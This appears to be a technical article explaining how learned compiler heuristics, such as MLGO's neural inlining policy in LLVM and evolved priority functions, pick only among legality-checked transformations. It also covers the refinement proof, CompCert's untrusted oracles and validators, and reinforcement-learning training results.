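# Learned compiler heuristics that choose only among semantics-preserving transformations

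## What a compiler decides, and what it must not change

A compiler translates source code into machine code that a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program to make it faster or smaller. For decades, engineers wrote by hand the rules for choosing which rewrites are worth making. Some compilers now leave part of that choice to a trained model, while ordinary compiler code still determines which rewrites are allowed and carries them out. If the model chooses badly, the program will be slower or larger than it could have been, but it should still do the same thing.

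A compiler does most of its rewriting on an intermediate representation (IR), the form in which it holds a program between source code and machine code. An IR breaks the statements of a language like C into simple instructions, so a loop, for example, becomes a few comparisons, labels and jumps. The compiler then runs a sequence of passes over the IR, each of which analyses the program or rewrites it in a particular way. In *Automating the Construction of Compiler Heuristics Using Machine Learning*, Stephenson (2006) worked with three compilers of between 300,000 and 1.2 million lines of code, and he put the number of optimizations in a typical compiler at more than a dozen.

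Inlining is one of the easiest optimizations to see at work. It replaces a call to a function with a copy of that function's body. In this C fragment, `f` calls `scale`:

```c
int scale(int x, int mode) {
    if (mode == 0)
        return x * 2;
    return convert(x, mode);
}

int f(int x) {
    return scale(x, 0) + 1;
}
```

After inlining, `f` contains the body of `scale`, with 0 in place of `mode`:

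```c
int f(int x) {
    int result;
    if (0 == 0)
        result = x * 2;
    else
        result = convert(x, 0);
    return result + 1;
}
```

Later passes can now determine that the test always succeeds, so they delete it and the branch that can never run, leaving only `return x * 2 + 1` in `f`. They could not do this in `scale` on its own, because `mode` might have any value there.

Inlining can also slow a program down. If `mode` had been unknown, the compiler would have copied both branches into `f` and every other function that calls `scale`. This copying makes the program larger, which can slow memory access, and leaves each function with more variables to fit into the processor's few fast registers. Stephenson reports that aggressive inlining leads to enormous slowdowns in some cases.

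### Legality and profitability

Each possible rewrite therefore raises two separate issues. Legality is whether the compiler can make the change at that place without altering what the program does, and profitability is whether the change is worth making. The compiler code that determines legality is called the legality check. For example, a compiler may be unable to inline a function from an external library because it does not have the source, however much faster the result would be. If the compiler does have the function body, whether to copy it is a question of profitability.

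A small example in Stephenson's thesis puts numbers on the difference. It concerns instruction scheduling, the pass that chooses the order in which instructions run. Four C statements each add the same value to one element of an array, and each statement becomes three instructions: load the element, add the value, store the result. Twelve instructions can stand in 12! = 479,001,600 different orders. Within each group of three, however, the load has to come before the add and the add before the store, and only one of the 3! = 6 possible arrangements satisfies that. The number of legal orders is

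12! / (3!)⁴ = 369,600

or one in 1,296. All of them leave the same numbers in the array, but they do not take the same time. On a simple hypothetical processor where each result takes two cycles to become available, 75,488 of the legal orders finish in 12 cycles, which is the best possible. The order of the original statements takes 20. So even after the legality check has thrown out nearly everything, about four in five of the remaining choices are slower than they need to be.

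A change can also look profitable and be illegal. The manual for LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework, gives an example. A function takes a flag and a number `v`, and returns 3 divided by `v` if the flag is true and 0 if it is false. A compiler could remove the branch, do the division every time, and discard the result when the flag is false, which looks profitable if the flag is nearly always true. But a call with a false flag and `v` equal to zero, which used to return 0, would now divide by zero.

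Stephenson considered legality the easier half of the compiler writer's job. He argued that the constraints are clear in most cases and that the writer can make a conservative assumption when they are not. This fits the scheduling example well, but some other cases less well. In LLVM's IR, replacing `v * 2` with `v + v` is wrong if `v` might be an "undef" value, a stand-in for things like uninitialized memory, because each use of such a value may yield a different number and the sum can then be odd. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Leroy and his collaborators found that many translations the compiler literature treats as obvious were surprisingly tricky to prove correct.

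### What counts as the same program

Any such proof needs an exact statement of what the compiler must preserve. Leroy starts from a program's observable behaviours: whether it terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" by executing an undefined operation, together with the input and output it performs along the way. Write S ⇓ B to mean that source program S can show behaviour B, and C ⇓ B to mean the same for the compiled program C. The strictest possible requirement is that the two have identical sets of behaviours:

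for every B: S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B

Requiring the machine code to have exactly the same behaviours as the source program is too strict to be useful. C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of some expressions, so a source program may have several permitted behaviours. The compiler picks one order, and the machine code has fewer behaviours than the source. Strict equality would also forbid the harmless deletion of a division whose result is never used, because if the divisor is zero, the source program goes wrong and the compiled program does not.

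Compilers instead work to a one-directional standard called refinement, under which the new program shows only behaviours that the old one allowed. In the form that leaves compilers room for such deletions, Leroy's definition is:

if S cannot go wrong, then for every B: C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

A transformation is "semantics-preserving" in exactly this sense, and compiler output that fails the test is a miscompilation. *Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024) treats refinement as the universal way to formulate compiler correctness. Refinement is also transitive, as *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* (2026) points out, so if every pass refines its input, the final program refines the original, however many passes there were. Speed and size are not observable behaviours, so the compiler is free to change them.

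The condition "if S cannot go wrong" gives the compiler a large exemption. Languages such as C, and IRs such as LLVM's, give certain operations, such as division by zero and reading through a null pointer, undefined behaviour. The specification places no requirement on the outcome of these operations, and the optimizer may assume that they never happen. Under LLVM's rules, the exemption also covers what the program does before the undefined behaviour, so if a program prints a line and then divides by zero, the compiler may remove the printing as well. *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* uses a stricter definition, under which the compiler may replace the undefined part but has to keep everything observable up to that point. Under either definition, the compiler may delete a division by zero but may not introduce one into a program that had none.

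### Why compilers rely on heuristics

A compiler usually has far too many legal options to find the most profitable one by timing them all. Many of the problems it faces are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case without the running time becoming impractical as the program grows. Stephenson lists ten such problems from the compiler literature, including scheduling with limited resources, register allocation (assigning a program's variables to registers), and "profitability determination" itself.

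The passes also interfere with one another. A scheduler often makes the program keep variables for longer, so the register allocator has more values to fit into registers at once. The best value for even a single setting can be hard to predict. Stephenson timed a small matrix multiplication while varying its unroll factor, the number of consecutive copies the compiler makes of the loop's body, from 1 to 128. The best value was 75, and the timing curve had many misleading dips elsewhere. Searching that setting jointly with two other loop optimizations would have meant trying 128,000 combinations for one small program on one processor.

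Compilers therefore use heuristics, hand-written rules that decide whether an allowed transformation is worth applying. A heuristic quickly gives a decent answer, but it may not be the best one. Heuristics also need a lot of upkeep. Researchers working on the Open Research Compiler, one of the systems Stephenson used, revised its loop-unrolling heuristic by hand between every major release.

List scheduling, a common method for ordering instructions, shows where a learned rule can replace a hand-written one. At each step, the scheduler lists the instructions that can legally come next and picks one. A popular rule picks the instruction with the longest chain of dependent work after it, measured in processor cycles. Picking at random would also produce a legal schedule, because every instruction on the list is legal at that point. In machine learning terms, the list is the action set, meaning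 the options at one decision point, and the rule that picks from it is the policy. The policy can be a one-line formula or a neural network, and the rest of the scheduler works the same way.

One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and occasionally receives a reward, a number that reflects how well its choices have worked out. The reward often comes late. Stephenson compares the process to brewing beer, where the brewer makes a series of decisions and finds out weeks later whether the batch is good. In a compiler, the state is a description of the code at the decision point, the action is one of the options in the action set, and the reward measures the result, such as how much the program shrank.

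Reinforcement learning suits this setting because there are no known correct decisions to learn from. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), who built a learned inlining policy into LLVM, observe that nobody knows whether inlining a given call is the optimal choice. But a compiler can compile the same code repeatedly with different choices and compare the outcomes.

### Priority functions

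By the late 1990s researchers had trained models for some compiler decisions, such as predicting which way a branch will go and choosing the order of instructions. Stephenson, Amarasinghe and colleagues at MIT made an explicit case for restricting the learning to profitability in *Meta Optimization* (2003). They observed that many heuristics depend on a single small formula, the priority function, which scores the compiler's options, and used register allocation as an example. When an allocator cannot fit all the variables into registers, it has to "spill" one, that is, keep it in slower main memory. In many allocators one priority function chooses which variable to spill, based on facts such as how often the program refers to each variable and how deeply nested the loops around it are. A poor choice makes the program spend more time fetching the value from memory, but does not change the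 value.

The group searched only for better priority functions and left the surrounding algorithms unchanged. They used genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, discards weak ones, and recombines and mutates the rest. Their population of 400 started as 399 random formulas and the function that came with the compiler. Over 50 generations, the system compiled benchmark programs with the formulas and favoured those that produced the fastest programs. The researchers thought it might be possible to evolve the underlying algorithm too, but chose not to because the search over formulas was far smaller and because "the underlying algorithm ensures optimization legality".

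Their best results on unfamiliar programs came from hyperblock formation. This optimization merges several branches of a program into one block. The processor handles every instruction in the block, then discards the effects of the branches that should not have run. Merging avoids the delay caused by guessing wrongly which way a branch will go, but too much of it makes the processor spend time on useless work. When the system evolved a separate function for each program, the programs ran 54% faster on average than with the compiler's own heuristic on the input used in training, and 23% faster on new input. A single general function, evolved on one set of programs, made twelve others 9% faster on average, though three of them became slightly slower. These figures come from a simulated processor and a modest collection of benchmarks, many of them multimedia programs, so they are weak evidence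 of how large the gains would be elsewhere.

The general function for prefetching, which moves data closer to the processor before the program needs it, worked less well on new programs. It sped up its training programs by 31% but a newer benchmark set by only 1%. The evolved function rarely prefetched, which suited the first set, but a couple of programs in the second needed aggressive prefetching and ran slower without it.

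In his 2006 thesis, Stephenson made the working method a general principle. He wrote that compiler writers tend to divide a heuristic into a phase that ensures correctness and a phase concerned with performance, which he called the "policy". If learning changes only the policy, then "any policy that a machine learning algorithm constructs will generate correct code". Trofin and colleagues cite the thesis for this separation when they explain why their framework replaces heuristics and leaves the semantics-preserving code unchanged.

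Leroy complained in 2009 that the literature on compilers inextricably mixes the parts of an algorithm that matter for correctness with the parts that matter for performance, and he took care to separate them in his own account. An engineer who wants to put a model into an existing pass may have to separate them first.

In a footnote to their 2003 paper, Stephenson and colleagues report that they left an image compressor out of their hyperblock experiments because it did not run properly when compiled with some of the priority functions. They remark good-humouredly that their system could also uncover bugs. A priority function only ranks options that the compiler already regards as legal, so the most likely cause is a fault in the compiler itself, in a legality check or in the code that carries out a transformation. The compiler's original heuristic had presumably never made the choices that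 exposed the fault.

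## Why any policy is safe, and on what conditions

A proof of only a few lines shows that any learned policy will generate correct code, although the image compressor that failed under some of Stephenson and colleagues' priority functions looks like a counterexample. The proof also shows what a compiler has to get right before this result applies to it.

### The proof

Write q ⊑ p for "program q refines program p", in Leroy's sense: if p cannot go wrong, every behaviour of q is also a behaviour of p. Suppose that a compiler holds a program p in its IR. It offers the policy an action set A(p), the transformations that it allows on p, and every transformation t in A(p) satisfies

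t(p) ⊑ p

A policy is any function that picks one member of A(p) or stops. If it picks t, the compiler applies t and computes the action set for the new program. A run starting from a program p₀ produces a series of programs p₁, p₂, …, and the claim is that every one of them refines p₀.

The proof uses the fact that refinement is reflexive and transitive. Every program refines itself by definition. For transitivity, suppose that r ⊑ q and q ⊑ p, and that p cannot go wrong. Then every behaviour of q is a behaviour of p, so q cannot go wrong either. Every behaviour of r is therefore a behaviour of q, and so of p, which means that r ⊑ p.

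The rest is induction on the number of steps:

- After no steps, the compiler still holds p₀, and p₀ ⊑ p₀ because refinement is reflexive.
- Suppose that pₙ ⊑ p₀ after n steps, and that the policy now picks t. Since t is in A(pₙ), the new program pₙ₊₁ = t(pₙ) satisfies pₙ₊₁ ⊑ pₙ. By transitivity, pₙ₊₁ ⊑ p₀.

So whenever the policy stops, the compiler holds a refinement of the original program.

The theorem holds however the policy chooses t. It covers a hand-written heuristic, a well-trained network, a network with random weights, and a model that an attacker trained to do as much damage as possible. Even if the attacker's model picks the worst member of A(p) every time, the resulting program may be slow or bloated, but it will still refine the original. The argument does not rely on tests of the model, so engineers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the argument.

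### Three calls, eight programs

In this C program, `g` contains three calls that the compiler could inline:

```c
int inc(int x) { return x + 1; }
int dbl(int x) { return x * 2; }
int neg(int x) { return -x; }

int g(int x) {
    return neg(dbl(inc(x)));
}
```

The policy answers yes or no for each call, so there are 2³ = 8 possible results:

| Inline `inc`? | Inline `dbl`? | Inline `neg`? | `g` returns |
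|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | `neg(dbl(inc(x)))` |
| yes | no | no | `neg(dbl(x + 1))` |
| no | yes | no | `neg(inc(x) * 2)` |
| no | no | yes | `-dbl(inc(x))` |
| yes | yes | no | `neg((x + 1) * 2)` |
| yes | no | yes | `-dbl(x + 1)` |
| no | yes | yes | `-(inc(x) * 2)` |
| yes | yes | yes | `-((x + 1) * 2)` |

For `x` = 4, every row gives −10. The rows differ in how many calls remain, and so in speed and size. An attacker who controls the policy can choose the row but can't change the answer.

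Now suppose that the inliner has a bug and pastes in function bodies as text, without parentheses. (C programmers know this mistake from macros, but it cannot happen in real compilers, which inline on the IR.) Six of the eight rows still give −10. But if the policy inlines both `inc` and `dbl`, the result contains `x + 1 * 2`, which multiplies before it adds. `g(4)` then returns −6, or −2 if the policy also inlines `neg`.

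Tests would not find this bug if the compiler's heuristic never inlined both functions. A compiler with one fixed heuristic only has to produce correct code for the choices that heuristic makes, but to be safe under any policy, it has to do so for every choice it offers, including those that no policy has made before. The compiler in the image compressor experiment probably did not meet this condition.

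### The four conditions

The proof assumes four conditions that a real compiler has to meet: sound transformations, a sound legality check, a contained policy and a sufficient specification.

The induction step assumes that t(p) ⊑ p for every t in A(p), which requires two pieces of compiler code to be correct. The code that carries out a transformation must produce a refinement wherever the transformation is legal, which the inliner without parentheses does not. The legality check must keep every illegal transformation out of A(p). In the division example from LLVM's manual, even if the code that moves the division ahead of the test is flawless, the legality check must reject the move unless it can establish that `v` is not zero. A legality check that is too strict does less harm, because the program only misses an optimization.

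The proof also assumes that the policy is contained, meaning that it terminates, returns one of the options and has no side effects. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) points out that users cannot tell a function that never finishes from one that takes prohibitively long. In practice, a policy therefore needs a time limit more than a proof of termination. A neural network of fixed size more or less has one, since it does the same amount of arithmetic for every decision.

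Even if the policy makes every decision promptly, compilation may never finish. Inlining a call to a recursive function, for example, leaves a new call to inline. Trofin and colleagues worried about a milder problem, that a misbehaving policy could produce correct IR that requires more and more computation in later passes. So they set a hard limit on growth in the number of instructions in a compilation unit (roughly, one source file).

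A model's answer is easy to keep in range when the question is simple. LLVM's *Machine Learning*, the project's guide to its learned heuristics, describes the exchange between compiler and model as essentially a function call, in which the compiler passes in arrays of numbers that describe the code and the model returns a single number. For inlining, that number means yes or no, and both answers are legal. When a policy picks from a longer list, it returns a position in the list, and the compiler must make sure that position holds a legal option.

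Side effects matter because a policy that could write to the compiler's memory could alter the program directly, and then pₙ₊₁ would no longer be t(pₙ). In LLVM's mode for finished models, the model is machine code inside the compiler, essentially loops that multiply matrices. Those loops write only to their own buffers if the tool that generated them works properly, so the tool belongs to the trusted base, the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

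Finally, the proof establishes only that the output refines the original program, so the user gets only the guarantees that refinement provides. These are strong for input and output. Leroy shows that refinement preserves every specification of a program's observable behaviour that rules out going wrong. Refinement is even stricter than some users need. If a program is required to print any prime number and it prints 7, a compiler that made it print 11 would meet the requirement but violate refinement.

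However, Leroy's observable behaviours do not include memory use, and his model gives programs infinite memory. A transformation that greatly increases a program's memory use therefore counts as a refinement, even if the program then crashes on a real machine.

### Heuristics inside a machine-checked proof

The evidence that a compiler's transformations are sound varies widely between compilers. It falls into roughly three grades: a machine-checked proof, an automatic check of individual rewrite rules, and testing alone.

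The CompCert compiler has a machine-checked proof. Its developers wrote most of the compiler in the language of Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Coq translates this code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, to produce a runnable compiler. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a platform for nuclear safety systems whose C code is compiled with CompCert. According to the paper, Coq rechecks the proof whenever someone builds CompCert from source. The platform strictly avoids CompCert extensions that lack a proof.

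For efficiency, CompCert's developers wrote several of its algorithms directly in OCaml, outside the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé call these algorithms "oracles". CompCert uses the oracles' results to guide its choices but does not rely on them being correct. The oracles are therefore untrained policies in the sense of the theorem.

Inlining is the simplest case. CompCert's *Module Inlining*, part of the compiler's published source, declares the heuristic in one line:

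```coq
Parameter should_inline: inlining_info -> ident -> function -> bool.
```

The heuristic takes information about the program, a function's name, and that function's definition, and returns true or false. The keyword `Parameter` declares the heuristic's type without defining it, so the correctness proof cannot use any fact about which functions the heuristic selects. The proof therefore holds for every heuristic of that type. An engineer could replace the OCaml heuristic with a neural network without changing the proof.

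This works only because the developers never wrote assumptions about what the oracles return into the Coq code. Monniaux and Boulmé give an example in which the Coq code declares an external function and assumes that its result is always at least 3, but the OCaml version returns 0. Coq can then prove that a test for "at least 3" always succeeds, even though the test fails when the program runs. They found no such assumption in CompCert's source.

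### Checking an untrusted answer

A register allocator can do more harm than `should_inline` because it can produce an illegal assignment. If it gives two variables the same register while the program still needs both, one will overwrite the other. To prevent this, a compiler could have the policy build the assignment one legal step at a time, or it could check the finished assignment, as CompCert does with its untrusted allocator.

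The check is the job of a validator, a function that compares a source program S with compiled code C and returns true only if it can establish that C preserves the semantics of S. Leroy calls a validator verified if it comes with a formal proof that its "true" is always right. Given such a validator and an untrusted compiler that turns S into C, he defines two new compilers:

Comp′(S) = C if Validate(S, C) is true, and an error otherwise

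Comp″(S) = C if Validate(S, C) is true, and S otherwise

The second version works only if S and C are in the same language, as they usually are for an optimization on the IR. Both versions are as trustworthy as a compiler with a full proof, because each returns either code that the validator accepted or something harmless. In the theorem's terms, the action set is now everything the validator would accept, and the compiler checks whether the policy's answer is in that set only after the policy has produced it. The same scheme can in principle check code written by a language model.

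CompCert's *Module Allocation* first compares the shape of the allocated code with the original, instruction by instruction. The rest of the validation follows *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010), whose algorithm works backwards through the code and collects equations between variables and the places that hold them. The small example below shows the original on the left and a faulty allocation on the right. The values of `a` and `b` arrive in registers R1 and R2.

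```text
t = a + b          R1 = R1 + R2
u = t * a          R1 = R1 * R1
return u           return R1
```

The allocator put `t` in R1, which already held `a`, although the program uses `a` again later. With `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, the original returns 21 and the allocated code returns 49. The validator works backward from the last line, where both programs must return the same value, so u = R1. For that to be true after the multiplication, both t = R1 and a = R1 must be true before it. The addition establishes t = R1 but overwrites the old value of R1, so the validator cannot justify a = R1 and rejects the allocation. If the allocator had put `t` in R3, the only equations left at the top would have been a = R1 and b = R2. Those match where the values arrive, so the validator would have accepted the allocation.

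Rideau and Leroy's algorithm also handles variables that the allocator keeps in memory or moves between locations partway through a function, and they proved it sound in Coq. Leroy recommends validation where the validator is smaller and simpler than the code it checks. He found validation particularly effective for advanced optimizations and less so for basic ones, which he proved correct directly.

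No validator can recognize every correct answer, because program equivalence is undecidable. A validator therefore has to reject any answer it cannot verify. A bad policy can give such answers, or illegal ones, and under Comp′ the user then gets an error and no program. Leroy's definition of a verified compiler allows this, and he remarks that even a compiler that fails on every input satisfies it, "although useless".

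### What the machine-checked proof takes on trust

CompCert has a trusted base too. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists its contents, which include the translation from Coq to OCaml, the OCaml compiler, the formal definition of C, and some unverified code at either end of the compiler. The trusted base also includes the assumption that the oracles, which are OCaml functions, behave like mathematical functions, always returning the same result for the same input.

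Keeping the policy contained depends partly on the assumption that an external function always returns the same result for the same input, which is easy to violate. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of an external function that adds one to a counter and returns the new value. Coq can prove that two calls to it return equal results, but in the running program they never do. CompCert's register allocator has a few global variables that persist between calls, so it might produce different allocations for the same function. This would matter only if CompCert called an oracle twice and relied on the results being equal. Monniaux and Boulmé consider that unlikely but not obviously impossible.

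CompCert-KVX, a version for another processor, wraps some of its oracles in a type that allows them to return a different result on each call. This makes the proofs more cumbersome, and all the code that calls these oracles has to use the same type.

Some learned policies choose partly at random. The induction proof still holds for random choices, because the compiler uses each answer once and never compares it with another. A Coq proof that treats the policy as a mathematical function is harder to apply, because a function always gives the same answer to the same input. Trofin and colleagues add some randomness to a model's decisions during training so that it tries new options. They warn engineers to remove it before shipping, mainly because users expect a compiler to produce identical output for identical input.

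CompCert has also had bugs, some of which could have produced incorrect code without warning. In one, a function declared a four-byte array called `t` and then, on the same line, a second array of the same size as `t`. CompCert made the second array three bytes long because it used the size of a different `t` outside the function. A proof that later passes preserve a program's meaning doesn't rule out this kind of bug, because the compiler misreads the program before those passes run.

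Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the formally verified operating system kernel seL4, objects to compiling it with CompCert because his team cannot be certain that CompCert and the seL4 proofs rest on the same assumptions about C. He considers it safer to compile the kernel with GCC and validate the result.

Still, a proof of this kind seems to make a large practical difference. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* reports that studies that tested compilers on artificially generated C programs found a bug rate in CompCert orders of magnitude lower than in ordinary compilers.

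### Rewrite rules checked by a solver

By 2009, Leroy's group had been working on CompCert for four years. It takes less work to check individual rewrite rules with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, as Alive does for LLVM. An engineer writes a rule as two short fragments of IR, before and after, plus any preconditions. Alive turns the rule into a formula that is true only for inputs on which the new fragment does something the old one did not allow. If the solver finds such an input, the rule is wrong and the input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule is correct for every input of the size checked.

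A rule that replaces `(x * 2) / 2` with `x` is wrong if the multiplication overflows. An unsigned 8-bit number wraps around to 0 after 255, so if `x` is 200, doubling it gives 400, which wraps to 144, and half of that is 72. The rule is correct under the precondition that the multiplication never wraps, which LLVM's IR can record as a flag on the instruction. This precondition is the rule's legality check, so the solver verifies the check and the transformation together.

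A proof in Alive does not necessarily cover the code that runs. LLVM's developers write their rewrites by hand in C++, and they can implement a correct Alive rule incorrectly. This risk is smaller in Cranelift, a code generator best known for compiling WebAssembly. Its developers use a small special-purpose language to write lowering rules, which turn IR instructions into machine instructions, and a tool generates the compiler's code from those rules. Researchers have built a verifier that checks the same rules with a solver, although it relies on the researchers' descriptions of what each instruction does.

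Solvers work best on short rewrites without loops. LLVM's guide lists two heuristics that a learned model can replace, inlining and register allocator eviction, and neither is a short, loop-free rewrite.

### Code that engineers only test

Most of LLVM and GCC has no proof of either kind. LLVM's developers have reviewed and tested their inliner and register allocator, and millions of people have used them, but nobody has proved that they preserve semantics. The phrase "already proved correct" therefore applies to CompCert and, with the gaps described above, to rewrite rules that have passed a solver, but not to the transformations a learned policy chooses among in production LLVM.

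LLVM does have the separation that Stephenson described. According to its guide, for instance, the model cannot override a programmer's "no inline" mark on a function. This separation keeps the policy from deciding which transformations are legal, but it does not ensure that the legality checks are correct. Researchers have found miscompilations in LLVM's passes, and Monniaux and Boulmé describe its rules for undefined values as notoriously difficult to get right.

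Trofin and colleagues put the compiler and its embedded model through the same release process as before. This is sensible, but compiler tests mostly exercise the choices that the current policy makes. A new policy may combine transformations in ways the old heuristic never did, such as inlining both `inc` and `dbl`, and trigger bugs that have been in the compiler for years.

The theorem suggests a way to look for such faults in advance. Engineers could compile one program many times with arbitrary choices at every decision point, then run each version and compare the outputs. If the program has no undefined behaviour and only one permitted output, any difference points to a fault in the compiler. Stephenson and colleagues did something close to this by accident when they compiled programs with randomly generated priority functions. The developers of CompCert-KVX already run a similar test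 that randomizes the C programs instead, compiling each one with both GCC and their own compiler and comparing a final checksum from the two versions when run.

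## Inlining decisions in LLVM

Trofin and colleagues at Google brought this design into a production compiler by replacing LLVM's inlining heuristic with a neural network. They started their framework, MLGO ("machine learning guided compiler optimizations"), with inlining for size, which aims for the smallest program rather than the fastest. They chose size because it is easy to measure and, unlike running time, doesn't vary between measurements. Small programs matter most on phones and on devices that reserve a fixed amount of space for system software.

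LLVM's developers had tuned the old heuristic for years. For each call, it estimates how large the callee (the function being called) would be after inlining, by simulating some of the clean-up that later passes would do. It then compares the estimate with a threshold that depends partly on how often the call runs. It gives certain callees bonuses, and it sometimes postpones a decision because inlining the caller into its own callers first may save more. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a later talk that Trofin co-authored, puts the heuristic at 2,115 lines of code.

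### From the call to the answer

LLVM's inliner starts with functions that call nothing else, then moves on to their callers, running clean-up passes along the way. When it inlines a call, any calls inside the copied body become new candidates. MLGO keeps this order and changes only how the inliner decides whether to inline each call.

Most of the steps at a call do not involve the model. LLVM's *MLInlineAdvisor.cpp*, the source file that connects the inliner to the model, runs these checks in order:

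1. If the call sits in code that can never run, LLVM leaves it alone.
2. If the programmer marked the callee `noinline`, or the function is calling itself, LLVM does not inline the call.
3. If the program has already grown too much, LLVM inlines only the calls that the programmer made mandatory.
4. If LLVM cannot inline the call correctly, it does not inline it.
5. If the programmer marked the callee `always_inline`, LLVM inlines the call.
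6. For any other call, LLVM collects the model's inputs and runs the model.

Users can also limit inlining for a whole program. *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* lists the options, including one that turns off all inlining except for functions marked `always_inline`.

The function behind the fourth check returns an estimate of the cost of inlining the call, or nothing if inlining would be incorrect. LLVM passes the estimate to the model as an input, so the new policy still uses a large part of the old heuristic, condensed into a single number.

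In the 2021 version, the model received 11 numbers, known as features:

| Subject | Features |
|---|---|
| Caller | basic blocks (stretches of code without branches); blocks that run only under some condition; places that use the function |
| Callee | the same three counts |
| Call | height in the call graph; estimated cost of inlining; constant arguments |
| Whole call graph | functions; calls between them |

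The call graph is the network of functions and the calls between them. For the call `scale(x, 0)` in the first section's example, the number of constant arguments is 1. This number is useful because a constant argument may allow later passes to delete a branch, as it did there. The height is the number of layers of calls beneath the caller. According to a comment in LLVM's source, this feature was critical when engineers trained a model to imitate the old heuristic.

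The model returns an integer, which LLVM treats as "don't inline" if it is zero and "inline" otherwise. Even a corrupted network that returned 7,000 would therefore produce one of the two legal decisions. If the decision is to inline, the inliner's existing code copies the callee's body into the caller. LLVM then updates the features that have changed and moves on to the next call.

### Scoring a decision

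To train the model, Trofin and colleagues describe inlining as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a problem for reinforcement learning. It has four parts:

- The state is the current call graph together with the call under consideration.
- The action is 1 (inline) or 0 (do not inline).
- The transition is whatever the compiler does next. It involves no chance, since the same action in the same state always leads to the same new state.
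- The reward is the number of bytes that the action saves.

Write S(f) for the size of function f in machine code. The reward for not inlining is 0, because nothing changes. The reward for inlining is

S(caller before) − S(caller after) + S(callee), if the compiler then deletes the callee

S(caller before) − S(caller after), if the callee remains

The compiler can delete a callee once nothing else uses it. Suppose inlining a 60-byte callee grows its caller from 200 to 240 bytes. The caller grows by less than 60 bytes because inlining removes the call and the clean-up passes simplify some of the code. If the compiler deletes the callee, the reward is 200 − 240 + 60 = 20 bytes. If the callee has to stay because another function calls it, the reward is 200 − 240 = −40 bytes.

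The value of an inlining decision can depend on later decisions. Suppose a 60-byte callee has two callers, and inlining it would add 25 bytes to each. Inlining the first call gives a reward of −25, because the second caller still needs the callee. Inlining the second gives −25 + 60 = 35, because the compiler can then delete the callee. Together the two decisions save 10 bytes, but a policy based only on immediate reward would not inline the first call.

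The compiler can't compute these rewards when it makes inlining decisions, because inlining works on the IR and S(f) is known only after a later pass produces machine code. The function may also change again as the compiler inlines more calls into it.

The original proposal to LLVM's developers, *A practical mechanism for applying Machine Learning for optimization policies in LLVM* (Trofin, 2020), describes a second model that predicts a function's machine-code size from its IR. Engineers used these predictions as rewards during training because simpler estimates, such as counting IR instructions, had proved too noisy.

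By 2021 the team had switched to the total reward, which they could measure exactly. Each reward is the change in the size of the whole program at one step, so the intermediate sizes cancel when the rewards are added up:

R = (size without inlining) − (size after all inlining decisions)

Two compilations are enough to find R, but the training algorithm no longer has information about which decisions were responsible for the result. Trofin and colleagues accepted that training would need more data and might produce a worse policy.

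### Three ways to train the policy

The team's main method was policy gradient. During training, the network gives a probability for each action, and the compiler picks an action at random according to those probabilities. After compiling a file, the compiler logs the features and decisions, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights θ in the direction

(R − B) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network assigned to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would most increase that probability. B is the baseline, the total reward that the old heuristic gets on the same file. If the policy gets a higher reward than the heuristic, R − B is positive and the update makes every decision in that compilation more likely; if it gets a lower one, the update makes them all less likely.

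The size without inlining appears in both R and B, so it cancels out in R − B. If the heuristic produces a file of 50,000 bytes and the policy produces one of 49,000, R − B is 1,000. Without the baseline, a policy could get a large reward just because any reasonable inliner would make the file much smaller.

Every decision in a compilation gets the same credit, even a bad one made alongside good ones. Averaging over many compilations separates the good decisions from the bad, because bad ones occur more often in compilations with poor results. The team used a refined version of this method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO often trains a second network to predict the remaining reward from the current state, but the 11 features contained too little information for that.

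Evolution strategies, the second method, ignores individual decisions altogether. The trainer makes many copies of the network and adds a different random change εᵢ to the weights of each. Each copy compiles some code and earns a total reward F. The trainer then moves the weights towards the changes that earned the most:

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) × Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where n is the number of copies, σ sets the size of the random changes and α the size of the step. This is easier to build, because the compiler doesn't have to log its decisions. It also needs much more computing: over 20 times as much for a policy of similar quality, by the team's estimate.

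A network with random weights makes poor inlining decisions, so the policy gradient method would waste a lot of time at the start. The team therefore first trained the network to imitate the old heuristic's decisions. This produced a network roughly as good as the heuristic, and reinforcement learning could then improve it.

Marinov, Agarwal and Trofin (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization*, used imitation learning to train a policy to do as well as the best combination of several existing policies, each good on some kinds of code and poor on others. After a few rounds, their inlining policy outperformed an initial one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

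### The 2021 results

Trofin and colleagues trained three policies on an internal Google search application of more than 28,000 IR modules, where a module usually corresponds to one source file. They compared the size of the resulting machine code with that from LLVM's strongest size setting, `-Oz`, which used the hand-written heuristic:

| Policy | Hidden layers | Size reduction | Parallel compilations in training | Training time |
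|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 2 | 4.95% | 100 | about 12 hours |
| Evolution strategies | 2 | 3.74% | 488 | about 60 hours |
| Evolution strategies, deeper network | 4 | 5.94% | 488 | about 150 hours |

The deeper network did best but used about 60 times as much compute as policy gradient. The table doesn't show whether evolution strategies would beat policy gradient on equal terms, because the team didn't report a policy gradient run with the deeper network.

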